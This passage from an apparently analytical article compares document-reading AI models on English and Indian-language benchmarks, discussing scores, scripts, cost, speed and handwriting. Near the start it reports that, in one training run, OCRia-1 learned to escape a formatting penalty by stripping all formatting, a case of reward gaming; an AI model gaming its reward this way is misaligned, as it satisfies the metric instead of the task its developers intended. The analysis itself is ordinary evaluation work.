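Developers of small readers can also choose training pages that match the job. The OCRia-1 team collected about a million PDFs and kept roughly 83,000 real pages, favouring material that document readers still get wrong. It added 18,000 synthetic pages, mostly of tables and charts. More than half of the real pages came from arXiv, the Internet Archive and the Library of Congress, which also supply about half of olmOCR-Bench. The model was therefore trained on many pages similar to the test pages, though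 not necessarily on the test pages themselves. Sarvam's training on scientific papers and historical manuscripts may have helped in the same way.

Pass-or-fail tests can catch a single wrong table cell, but a nearly correct table can score no better than a missing one. OCRia-1's developers therefore combined 34 rewards and penalties, many of which give partial credit.

Such rewards need careful balancing. In one training run, the model learned to avoid a penalty for excess formatting by removing all formatting, and its overall score fell. Developers of general-purpose models have to balance rewards across a far wider range of tasks, so they are less likely to put this much effort into table cells.

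Most of the small readers with published details started from general-purpose models. olmOCR 2 started from an Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters, according to the Allen Institute's *olmOCR-2-7B-1025-FP8*, and IndicOCR's text recogniser is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B. Sarvam Vision is unusual because it started from a base model that Sarvam says it built itself. That matters for Sarvam's claim to independence, but the other readers' scores suggest that good document parsing doesn't require an in-house base model.

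### Newer readers

The September table in *IndicOCR*, which also covers English pages, ranks Chandra OCR 2 first with 85.9%. Sarvam Vision is second with 84.3%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 82.6% and IndicOCR itself with 82.2%. Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 80.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored 78.0%. Sarvam Vision's row repeats its February results.

Chandra OCR 2's total is also the same as the one Datalab published for the full benchmark, which raises the question of whether the IndicOCR team copied it. The category scores suggest not:

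| Category | Datalab, full benchmark | LightOn's post, full benchmark | *IndicOCR*, English pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv maths | 90.2 | 86.9 | 86.7 |
| Old scans with maths | 89.3 | 89.1 | 88.2 |
| Tables | 89.9 | 92.1 | 92.2 |
| Old scans | 49.8 | 51.1 | 51.0 |
| Headers and footers | 92.5 | 91.4 | 91.5 |
| Multi-column | 83.5 | 82.1 | 84.7 |
| Long tiny text | 92.1 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Baseline | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
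| Reported total | 85.9 | 85.8 | 85.9 |

The middle column's figures come from a post by LightOn, the French company behind LightOnOCR, as reprinted in the OCRia-1 report. The *IndicOCR* scores are much closer to these than to Datalab's. The two sets differ most on multi-column pages, where the English filter removed 49 of 231 pages. They also differ by about four tests on old scans with maths, a category the filter didn't change. The IndicOCR team therefore probably did its own run of Chandra OCR 2 on the English pages.

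Chandra OCR 2 scored about 1.6 points higher than Sarvam Vision, slightly more than the 1.2-point sampling margin. Chandra did better on tables, tiny text, multi-column pages and old scans with maths, while Sarvam Vision's main advantage was in headers and footers.

The October report on OCRia-1 covers more of the newer readers. Its main comparison lists OCRia-1 at 90.5% on olmOCR-Bench, but that figure averages only tables and the two kinds of maths, so it isn't directly comparable with Sarvam Vision's 84.3%. The table below adds the official totals, mostly as the developers published them, along with averages that leave out headers and footers.

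| System | Parameters | Official total | Without headers | Tables and maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Parser2-Pro | 35 billion | 87.6 | 86.4 | 90.2 |
| LightOnOCR-3 | 4 billion | 86.3 | 85.9 | 90.1 |
| Chandra OCR 2 | 4 billion | 85.8 | 85.0 | 89.4 |
| OCRia-1 | 4 billion | 84.6 | 85.1 | 90.5 |
| Sarvam Vision (English pages) | 3 billion | 84.3 | 82.6 | 85.3 |
| dots.mocr | 3 billion | 83.9 | 82.4 | 87.4 |
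| Surya OCR 2 | 0.65 billion | 83.3 | 82.0 | 85.4 |
| olmOCR 2 | 7 billion | 82.3 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| Mistral OCR 4.1 | Not given | 81.9 | 80.6 | 80.3 |
| LightOnOCR-2 | 1 billion | 75.2 | 83.2 | 88.1 |

Sarvam Vision's 84.3% would put it fifth of these ten. The gaps between it and OCRia-1, dots.mocr and Surya OCR 2 are too small to be meaningful. Infinity-Parser2-Pro and LightOnOCR-3 are far enough ahead that sampling error probably doesn't explain their lead.

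Sarvam Vision ranks eighth on tables and maths, five points behind OCRia-1. Its strong header score makes up for much of this gap in the official total. A publisher that wants formulas and tables from research papers would therefore have several better models to try, including the much smaller LightOnOCR-2, whose total is low because it keeps headers.

The ranking also depends on who ran the tests. Sarvam Vision's 84.3% would beat every score the OCRia-1 team got when it reran competing models. But 84.3% is the developer's own figure, so it is fairer to compare it with the scores other developers reported for their own models.

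Some new versions did no better on this benchmark than earlier ones. Mistral OCR 4.1 scored 81.9% on all pages, almost the same as Mistral OCR 3 scored on the English pages. PaddleOCR-VL stayed near 79% through three versions. Their developers may have worked on things that olmOCR-Bench doesn't test.

Kumar promised new vision models in late November, according to Faisal, but they don't appear to be out as of 5 December. The model Sarvam released on 22 November was a language model, as Kanchwala describes in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. Neither the September nor the October comparison lists Sarvam Vision 1.5 separately, so the company's place in these rankings is still based on its February score.

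### Which categories still separate the systems

The best scores have risen most on old scans, formulas and tables. This table compares Sarvam Vision with the highest and lowest scores among the other nine systems in the October comparison:

| Category | Sarvam Vision, English pages | Highest, October | Lowest, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scans with maths | 81.0 | 91.3 | 72.3 |
| Old scans | 49.8 | 58.2 | 41.8 |
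| Long tiny text | 91.0 | 93.7 | 81.4 |
| Tables | 88.3 | 92.9 | 84.3 |
| arXiv maths | 86.5 | 91.1 | 82.6 |
| Headers and footers | 96.3 | 95.8 | 19.7 |
| Multi-column | 82.2 | 85.6 | 81.6 |
| Baseline | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.5 |

The baseline check no longer separates good readers. Multi-column pages hardly do, since the nine systems score within four points of one another, though all of them still fail at least 14% of those tests. Some of these failures are probably due to errors in the benchmark, because the audit by Rigal and colleagues found several wrong reference answers in that category.

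On old scans, by contrast, most of the failures examined were model errors, according to the audit. Even a system that reads modern print almost perfectly can fail on the handwritten letters in this category. The Allen Institute gives the example of a letter that Abraham Lincoln wrote on 10 January 1864. Earlier versions of olmOCR kept misreading the date. olmOCR 2 reads it correctly but still scores only about 48% on old scans.

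Infinity-Parser2-Pro has the best published score on old scans among these systems, 58.2%, nearly six points ahead of LightOnOCR-3. With only 526 tests, a gap of that size could be due to chance, and Infinity-Parser2-Pro scored just 51.0% when the OCRia-1 team reran it. Sarvam Vision also has the most room to improve on old scans, which account for 6.3 of the 15.7 points between its total and a perfect score.

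General-purpose models have lost their clearest advantage over specialised readers, which was on old scans with maths. In February, the two Gemini models scored highest on these, at about 85%. Six specialised readers in the October comparison scored above 85%, and four of them reached at least 89%. Google and OpenAI have released newer models than the ones in these comparisons, so general-purpose models may have caught up again.

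### Cost and speed

Specialised readers are cheap enough that price matters little for small jobs, but for large ones, running an open model can cost far less than paying for a service. The Allen Institute estimates that olmOCR 2 can process 10,000 pages for less than $2 on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. At Sarvam's price of ₹0.50 a page, the same job costs ₹5,000, or about $50. However, Sarvam's price covers a working service, while the $2 estimate excludes the staff needed to set up and maintain the model.

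Sarvam hasn't published a speed in pages per second, but some of its competitors have:

| System | Chip | Pages per second | Time for a million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCRia-1 | Nvidia B200 | 10.2 | 1.1 days |
| IndicOCR | Nvidia H100 | 6.3 | 1.8 days |
| Surya OCR 2 | Nvidia RTX 5090 | 5 | 2.3 days |
| Chandra OCR 2 | Nvidia H100 | 2 | 5.8 days |

The B200 is newer and faster than the H100, and the RTX 5090 is a consumer graphics card. The pages also differed, so only large gaps in speed are meaningful. IndicOCR was about three times as fast as Chandra OCR 2 on the same kind of chip, but scored 3.7 points lower on the English pages. For an archive that can wait a week, Chandra's extra accuracy is probably worth the time.

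These speeds come from processing dozens of pages at once, which can make each page take longer. When IndicOCR went from 32 simultaneous requests to 256, the time for a typical page rose from 3.3 seconds to 28, while its overall speed rose only from 5.1 pages per second to 6.3.

OCRia-1's speed comes largely from speculative decoding. A small model predicts the next 31 tokens, and the main model checks them all in one step. It accepts the predictions up to the first mistake, which typically yields 12 to 17 tokens per step instead of one. Together with compression and faster software, this made OCRia-1 about nine times as fast as the same model on standard software. Sarvam's state-space design is therefore one of several ways to make a document reader efficient. OCRia-1 also has layers that keep a running state, so one model can use both approaches.

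Customers who run Sarvam Vision through Amazon pay Sarvam $5 an hour for batch processing. Before Amazon's charges, this is cheaper than paying per page above about 1,000 pages an hour. Chandra OCR 2 can read about 7,200 pages an hour on an H100, so Sarvam Vision could probably exceed 1,000 easily on similar hardware.

An Indian archive with its own hardware could also use IndicOCR, which covers the same 22 Indian languages. Its licence allows free use inside an organisation, including most businesses, but a company generally needs permission to sell it as a service. IndicOCR scores about two points lower than Sarvam Vision on the English pages of olmOCR-Bench.

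## Does the lead carry over to other tests and to Indian languages?

Sarvam Vision's lead over Gemini mostly disappears in tests run by others. Sarvam reported that its model beat Gemini 3 Pro in all 22 official Indian languages on the company's own benchmark. But in September, Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat, the developers of IndicOCR, published results in which the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about a point higher than Sarvam Vision on another benchmark of English documents, slightly higher on printed text in most Indian languages, and much higher on handwriting. Sarvam Vision kept a huge lead in Manipuri and Santali, probably because Gemini can't read the scripts on those pages.

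### OmniDocBench

OmniDocBench is a document-parsing benchmark with academic papers, financial reports and handwritten notes, among other documents. Unlike olmOCR-Bench, it compares the whole page with a reference and gives partial credit. The overall score averages three measures:

- **Text** uses edit distance divided by the length of the text, so 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong.
- **Formulas** use character detection matching (CDM). A program draws the model's formula and the correct one, then counts the symbols that match. If a model writes *d* = *WL*²/48*EI* instead of *d* = *WL*³/48*EI*, nine of the ten symbols match and it scores 90.
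- **Tables** use tree-edit-distance-based similarity (TEDS), which treats a table as a tree with rows as branches and cells as leaves. It counts the changes needed to turn one tree into the other.

For example, a table with three rows of two cells has ten parts: the table itself, three rows and six cells. A model that leaves out a row misses three parts, the row and its two cells, and scores 70. A model that writes "13" for "18" in one cell is counted as making half a change, because half of the cell's text is wrong, and scores 95. A second version of the measure, TEDS-S, compares only the structure, so the wrong digit would not lower the score.

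$$\text{overall} = \frac{100 \times (1 - \text{text edit distance}) + \text{CDM} + \text{TEDS}}{3}$$

Sarvam AI tested its model on the 628 English pages of version 1.5, where it scored 93.28 overall. Kumar described this as close to the state of the art, according to IANS, so at least one system scored higher. Sarvam never claimed first place on this benchmark.

Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat used version 1.6. Its English part has 610 pages, according to Sankrityayan (2026), in *Bodhan AI Releases Four Indic Models for OCR, Translation and Speech*. These are the scores in *IndicOCR*:

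| System | Overall | Text edit distance (lower is better) | Formulas | Tables | Table structure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.6 | 96.36 | 0.03 | 98.55 | 93.37 | 96.33 |
| Chandra OCR 2 | 93.11 | 0.04 | 96.93 | 86.07 | 90.34 |
| IndicOCR | 92.76 | 0.04 | 97.53 | 85.10 | 90.58 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.46 | 0.04 | 95.42 | 85.87 | 90.98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.15 | 0.06 | 95.53 | 83.46 | 88.77 |
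| Surya OCR 2 | 91.13 | 0.04 | 95.67 | 81.61 | 86.37 |
| Sarvam Vision | 90.08 | 0.04 | 97.62 | 76.82 | 82.01 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 86.71 | 0.09 | 89.48 | 79.79 | 85.19 |
| Nemotron Parse 2 | 79.12 | 0.16 | 78.94 | 74.32 | 81.09 |

Sarvam Vision came seventh of nine because of its table score. It did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on text and formulas, and only PaddleOCR-VL had a higher formula score. With Gemini's table score, Sarvam Vision's overall score would have been 92.3, more than a point above Gemini's.

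Sarvam Vision seems to lose points on tables because it gets their structure wrong, not because it misreads numbers. It trails Gemini by 6.6 points on the full table measure and by 6.8 on the measure that ignores the cells' contents. This is surprising because Sarvam trained the model specifically on how cells relate to one another, and it scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the olmOCR-Bench tables. But the olmOCR-Bench tests check only a few cells per page, so they can miss a badly merged heading.

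The output format could also have lowered the score. If the testers collected tables in Markdown, those with merged cells would lose points however well the model had read them. *IndicOCR* doesn't say which format they used.

The drop from 93.28 to 90.08 doesn't show that the model got worse, because the benchmark's version, the pages and the tester all changed. Sarvam had published no score for version 1.6, so the IndicOCR team presumably ran the test. Reruns by outsiders can score several points lower than developers' own tests.

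The two English benchmarks rank the same systems very differently. In the same team's results, PaddleOCR-VL 1.6 came first on OmniDocBench but seventh of nine on the English part of olmOCR-Bench, while Sarvam Vision came seventh on OmniDocBench and second on olmOCR-Bench. GPT-5.6-sol scored 79.3% on olmOCR-Bench's arXiv maths but 95.42 for formulas on OmniDocBench. Its LaTeX evidently contained most of the right symbols, which fits the earlier evidence that general-purpose models fail many olmOCR-Bench tests because of formatting.

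I would not call either benchmark better, but a four-point lead on one of them is weak evidence that a model reads English documents better in general.

### How word accuracy works

The tests in Indian languages use word accuracy, which is based on the word error rate:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}, \qquad \text{word accuracy} = 100 \times (1 - \text{word error rate})$$

*S* is the number of words the model got wrong, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words in the correct text. Suppose the correct text is "The river flooded in August", which has five words:

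| Model's output | Wrong | Left out | Added | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The river flooded in Angust | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| The river in August | 0 | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| The river flooded in August in August in August in August | 0 | 0 | 6 | −20 |

The last output contains every correct word but scores below zero because it has more errors than the correct text has words. Language models sometimes get stuck like this. In *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?*, Singh (2026) tested ten systems on Hindi and found that DeepSeek-OCR occasionally produced up to 71 times as much text as it should have. If the number of words grew in the same proportion, such an output would score about −6,900. The mean score of one such output and 99 perfect transcriptions would be about 30. Singh therefore reports the median, and DeepSeek-OCR had the best median of the ten.

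*GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) caps error rates at 1, so no transcription can score below zero.

Word accuracy is a strict measure because a word with one wrong vowel sign counts as wrong. A different punctuation mark attached to the word can also make it count as wrong, unless the tester removes punctuation first.

### Sarvam's own test in 22 languages

Sarvam built the Sarvam Indic OCR Bench because it knew of no benchmark for Indian languages as good as the best English ones. The benchmark contains 20,267 samples from documents dating from 1800 to the present, with scans of varying quality. Each sample is one block, such as a paragraph, so the benchmark tests how well a model reads words, not whether it can put the blocks on a page in the right order.

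Sarvam Vision had the highest word accuracy in 21 of the 22 languages. The exception was Odia, where Google Cloud Vision, Google's dedicated OCR service, led by a quarter of a point. The table shows some of the languages, with averages calculated from all 22:

| System | Hindi | Odia | Sanskrit | Maithili | Average of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Vision | 95.91 | 81.95 | 81.65 | 81.95 | 87.4 |
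| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.12 | 75.39 | 76.62 | 50.96 | 82.5 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 90.94 | 82.20 | 64.90 | 49.04 | 78.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.08 | 57.22 | 4.25 | 26.07 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.86 | 10.53 | −21.22 | 13.68 | 38.6 |

GPT-5.2 scored below zero in Sanskrit. It reads Hindi fairly well, and Sanskrit is usually written in the same script, so the negative score probably came from adding a lot of text that wasn't on the page.

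Sarvam Vision beat Gemini 3 Pro in every language, but usually not by much. The median lead was 2.6 points, and the lead was less than one point in Nepali, Tamil, Manipuri and Hindi. Maithili, Santali and Kashmiri together account for more than half of the difference between the two averages.

If the models were equally good and each language were a coin toss, Sarvam Vision would win all 22 about once in four million tries. So luck is not a plausible explanation, but a small difference in set-up could explain the result. A lead of 2.6 points means that Gemini got about one more word wrong in every 38. If Gemini wrote some numerals or sentence endings differently from the reference, and Sarvam counted those words as wrong, that could produce a lead of this size across many languages.

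Sarvam also chose the samples and trained the model, so the test scans may resemble the training data even if no page is in both.

Outsiders may not be able to check any of this. In its February launch post, Sarvam said it was "releasing" the benchmark, but a later copy of the post has "creating" instead, so the company may never have published the samples.

### Printed pages in Bodhan AI's test

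The best check on Sarvam's claim is the printed-text test in *IndicOCR*, which covers the same 22 languages and English. It also measures word accuracy and, according to Sankrityayan, uses single blocks as samples.

The testers had ties to Sarvam. Pratyush Kumar co-founded AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and Vivek Raghavan worked with it before they started Sarvam. IndicOCR uses the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, from Sarvam's 30-billion-parameter language model. But IndicOCR also competes directly with Sarvam Vision, and the test is internal to its developers. They ranked Sarvam Vision first on printed text, ahead of their own system, and well down the list on OmniDocBench, so there is no clear sign of favouritism in either direction.

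Sarvam Vision scored 86.6 overall, IndicOCR 86.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.4. Sarvam Vision's lead over Gemini is larger here than the one Sarvam reported, but it comes from two languages in which Gemini scored near zero, Manipuri (0.8) and Santali (0.2). Without them, Gemini leads by 88.0 to 87.5. Gemini scored higher than Sarvam Vision in 14 of the 23 languages, including English, and tied in three.

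| Language | Sarvam Vision, Sarvam's test | Gemini 3 Pro, Sarvam's test | Sarvam Vision, Bodhan's test | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Bodhan's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 95.9 | 95.1 | 95.7 | 96.3 |
| Tamil | 93.4 | 92.7 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| Odia | 82.0 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 84.8 |
| Kashmiri | 55.9 | 44.5 | 43.3 | 38.1 |
| Maithili | 82.0 | 51.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Manipuri | 90.1 | 89.3 | 81.9 | 0.8 |
| Santali | 80.3 | 64.0 | 71.9 | 0.2 |
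| Average of the other 20 Indian languages, without Manipuri and Santali | 87.6 | 83.1 | 87.1 | 87.5 |

Most of the 0.5-point gap comes from Odia, where Gemini leads by 7.3 points. In most languages the two models are within about a point, and *IndicOCR* doesn't give the number of samples, so such small differences shouldn't count for much. Both models get more than half the words wrong in Kashmiri.

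Across the 20 languages in the last row, Sarvam Vision's average is almost the same in both tests, so the tests look about equally hard. Gemini's average, however, is 4.4 points higher in Bodhan's test. Google may have improved the model between versions, or Sarvam's set-up may have lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score, as it probably did with formulas. Neither test includes both versions of Gemini, so it is impossible to tell which.

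Maithili shows how much the choice of samples can matter. Gemini trailed by 31 points in Sarvam's test but tied in Bodhan's. In Sarvam's test, Surya scored 81.85 in Hindi but 1.94 in Maithili. Both languages now usually use Devanagari, so a model that can read one should be able to read much of the other. Sarvam's collection goes back to 1800, so some of its Maithili samples may be in Tirhuta, an older script for the language. The launch post doesn't list the scripts.

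### Why Gemini scored almost zero in Manipuri and Santali

Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.3 in Manipuri in February, and its successor is unlikely to have lost the ability to read Manipuri. A much better explanation for the lower score is that the two tests used different scripts.

People write Manipuri, also called Meitei, in both the Bengali script and Meitei Mayek, as MWire Labs' *NE-OCR* notes. They write Santali in at least four scripts, Ol Chiki, Bengali, Odia and Devanagari, according to Sarkar et al. Gemini reads Bengali, Odia and Devanagari well in other languages, so it is likely to fail completely only on Meitei Mayek and Ol Chiki.

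*IndicOCR* doesn't name the scripts in its test, but Sankrityayan reports that the system reads 13. Apart from Manipuri and Santali, the 22 Indian languages and English normally need only 11: Latin, Devanagari, Bengali, Gujarati, Gurmukhi, Odia, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam and Perso-Arabic. Meitei Mayek and Ol Chiki would bring the total to 13, so the test pages in Manipuri and Santali are probably in those two scripts.

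Surya OCR 2, Gemma-4-31B and Chandra OCR 2 all scored between 0 and 0.2 in both languages. But in Sarvam's test, earlier versions of Surya and Gemma scored 67 and 66 in Manipuri, which they could hardly have done with an unfamiliar script. Sarvam's Manipuri samples are therefore probably mostly in Bengali script, which Sarvam AI also uses for the language's name on its website.

The evidence on Santali is less clear. Sarvam writes the language's name in Ol Chiki on its website, but Gemini 3 Pro's 64.0 and Surya's 31.2 are too high for models that can't read the script and rather low for models that can. These scores would be consistent with a mixture of scripts.

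A model that writes the wrong script would also be expected to score near zero, because it produces roughly the right number of words but gets every one wrong, so its error rate is close to 1. Kargaran and colleagues found this behaviour in most of the 14 models they tested on 158 scripts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lighter relative of Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered in the wrong script about 70% of the time when each script counted equally, and returned nothing only 0.5% of the time. An archive that processed Ol Chiki pages with such a model could end up with thousands of pages of fluent text in another script and no error messages.

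Sarvam Vision reads about 82% of the words in Manipuri and 72% in Santali, on pages where the general-purpose models read almost none. IndicOCR does slightly better, with 83.8% and 74.7%. But the overall average gives Santali, with about 7 million speakers in India's 2011 census, the same weight as Hindi, with more than 500 million. Someone choosing a model should look up the score for their own language and check which script their documents use.

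### Handwriting

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than Sarvam Vision in Bodhan's handwriting test, which covers English and 12 Indian languages. Gemini scored 72.0 overall, compared with 66.7 for IndicOCR and 55.4 for Sarvam Vision. It beat Sarvam Vision in all 13 languages, by margins from 6.7 points in English to 26.1 in Odia.

For an archive with Tamil land records, whether the records are printed or handwritten matters more than anything in olmOCR-Bench. Either model should get about 94% of the words right in printed records. In handwritten ones, Sarvam Vision would get about 60% right and Gemini about 80%, so both models' transcripts would need a lot of correction.

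A different test had the opposite order. Bhattacharyya, Mondal and Jawahar, in *IndicPage-OCR*, compared "Sarvam OCR" with "Gemini Flash" on 500 handwritten pages in each of four languages. They don't give the version of either model. Their error rates, converted to word accuracy, are on the right:

| Language | Sarvam Vision, Bodhan's test | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Bodhan's test | Sarvam OCR, Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Gemini Flash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues |
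|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 72.3 | 83.1 | 93.2 | 92.9 |
| Bengali | 58.3 | 74.8 | 94.6 | 94.2 |
| Tamil | 60.5 | 80.5 | 96.2 | 95.7 |
| Telugu | 59.1 | 72.0 | 96.7 | 96.2 |

Sarvam's lead in the second test is less than half a point in every language. Those pages were probably much easier, because Chandra also did far better on them than its newer version did in Bodhan's test. Good models tend to score similarly on easy pages, so Bodhan's result is stronger evidence about difficult handwriting. The second test does show that Sarvam's system can read clear handwriting very accurately.

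Singh, Prakash and Lone (2026), in *DohaScript*, got a Hindi result close to Bodhan's. They asked 531 people, most of them from schools and colleges, to copy out the same six traditional couplets. Sarvam's system had a word error rate of 0.272, or a word accuracy of 72.8, compared with 72.3 in Bodhan's test. When they used an image generator to produce 60 pages of imitation handwriting with the same couplets, Sarvam's word accuracy rose to 85.8. Synthetic pages can thus make a system seem much better at reading handwriting than it is. The study didn't test Gemini.

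Part of general-purpose models' advantage may come from their broader knowledge of what people write. In *AI v. Tagore*, Mitra (2026) tested Sarvam's model and Gemini on manuscripts by the Bengali poet Rabindranath Tagore, who turned his many crossings-out into drawings. Sarvam's model went wrong in the first line and inserted the English word "parser" in Bengali letters. Gemini recognised the manuscript as Tagore's and got most of the opening of a famous song right.

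On a less familiar poem, Gemini transcribed the first line correctly and then wrote verses that were wrong but sounded like Tagore. For example, it turned "the foreigner" into "she who delights". Any Bengali reader would recognize Sarvam's errors as nonsense, but some of Gemini's could pass for the poet's own words. Although the test was informal and used only a handful of images, it shows that word accuracy doesn't measure how hard errors are to notice.
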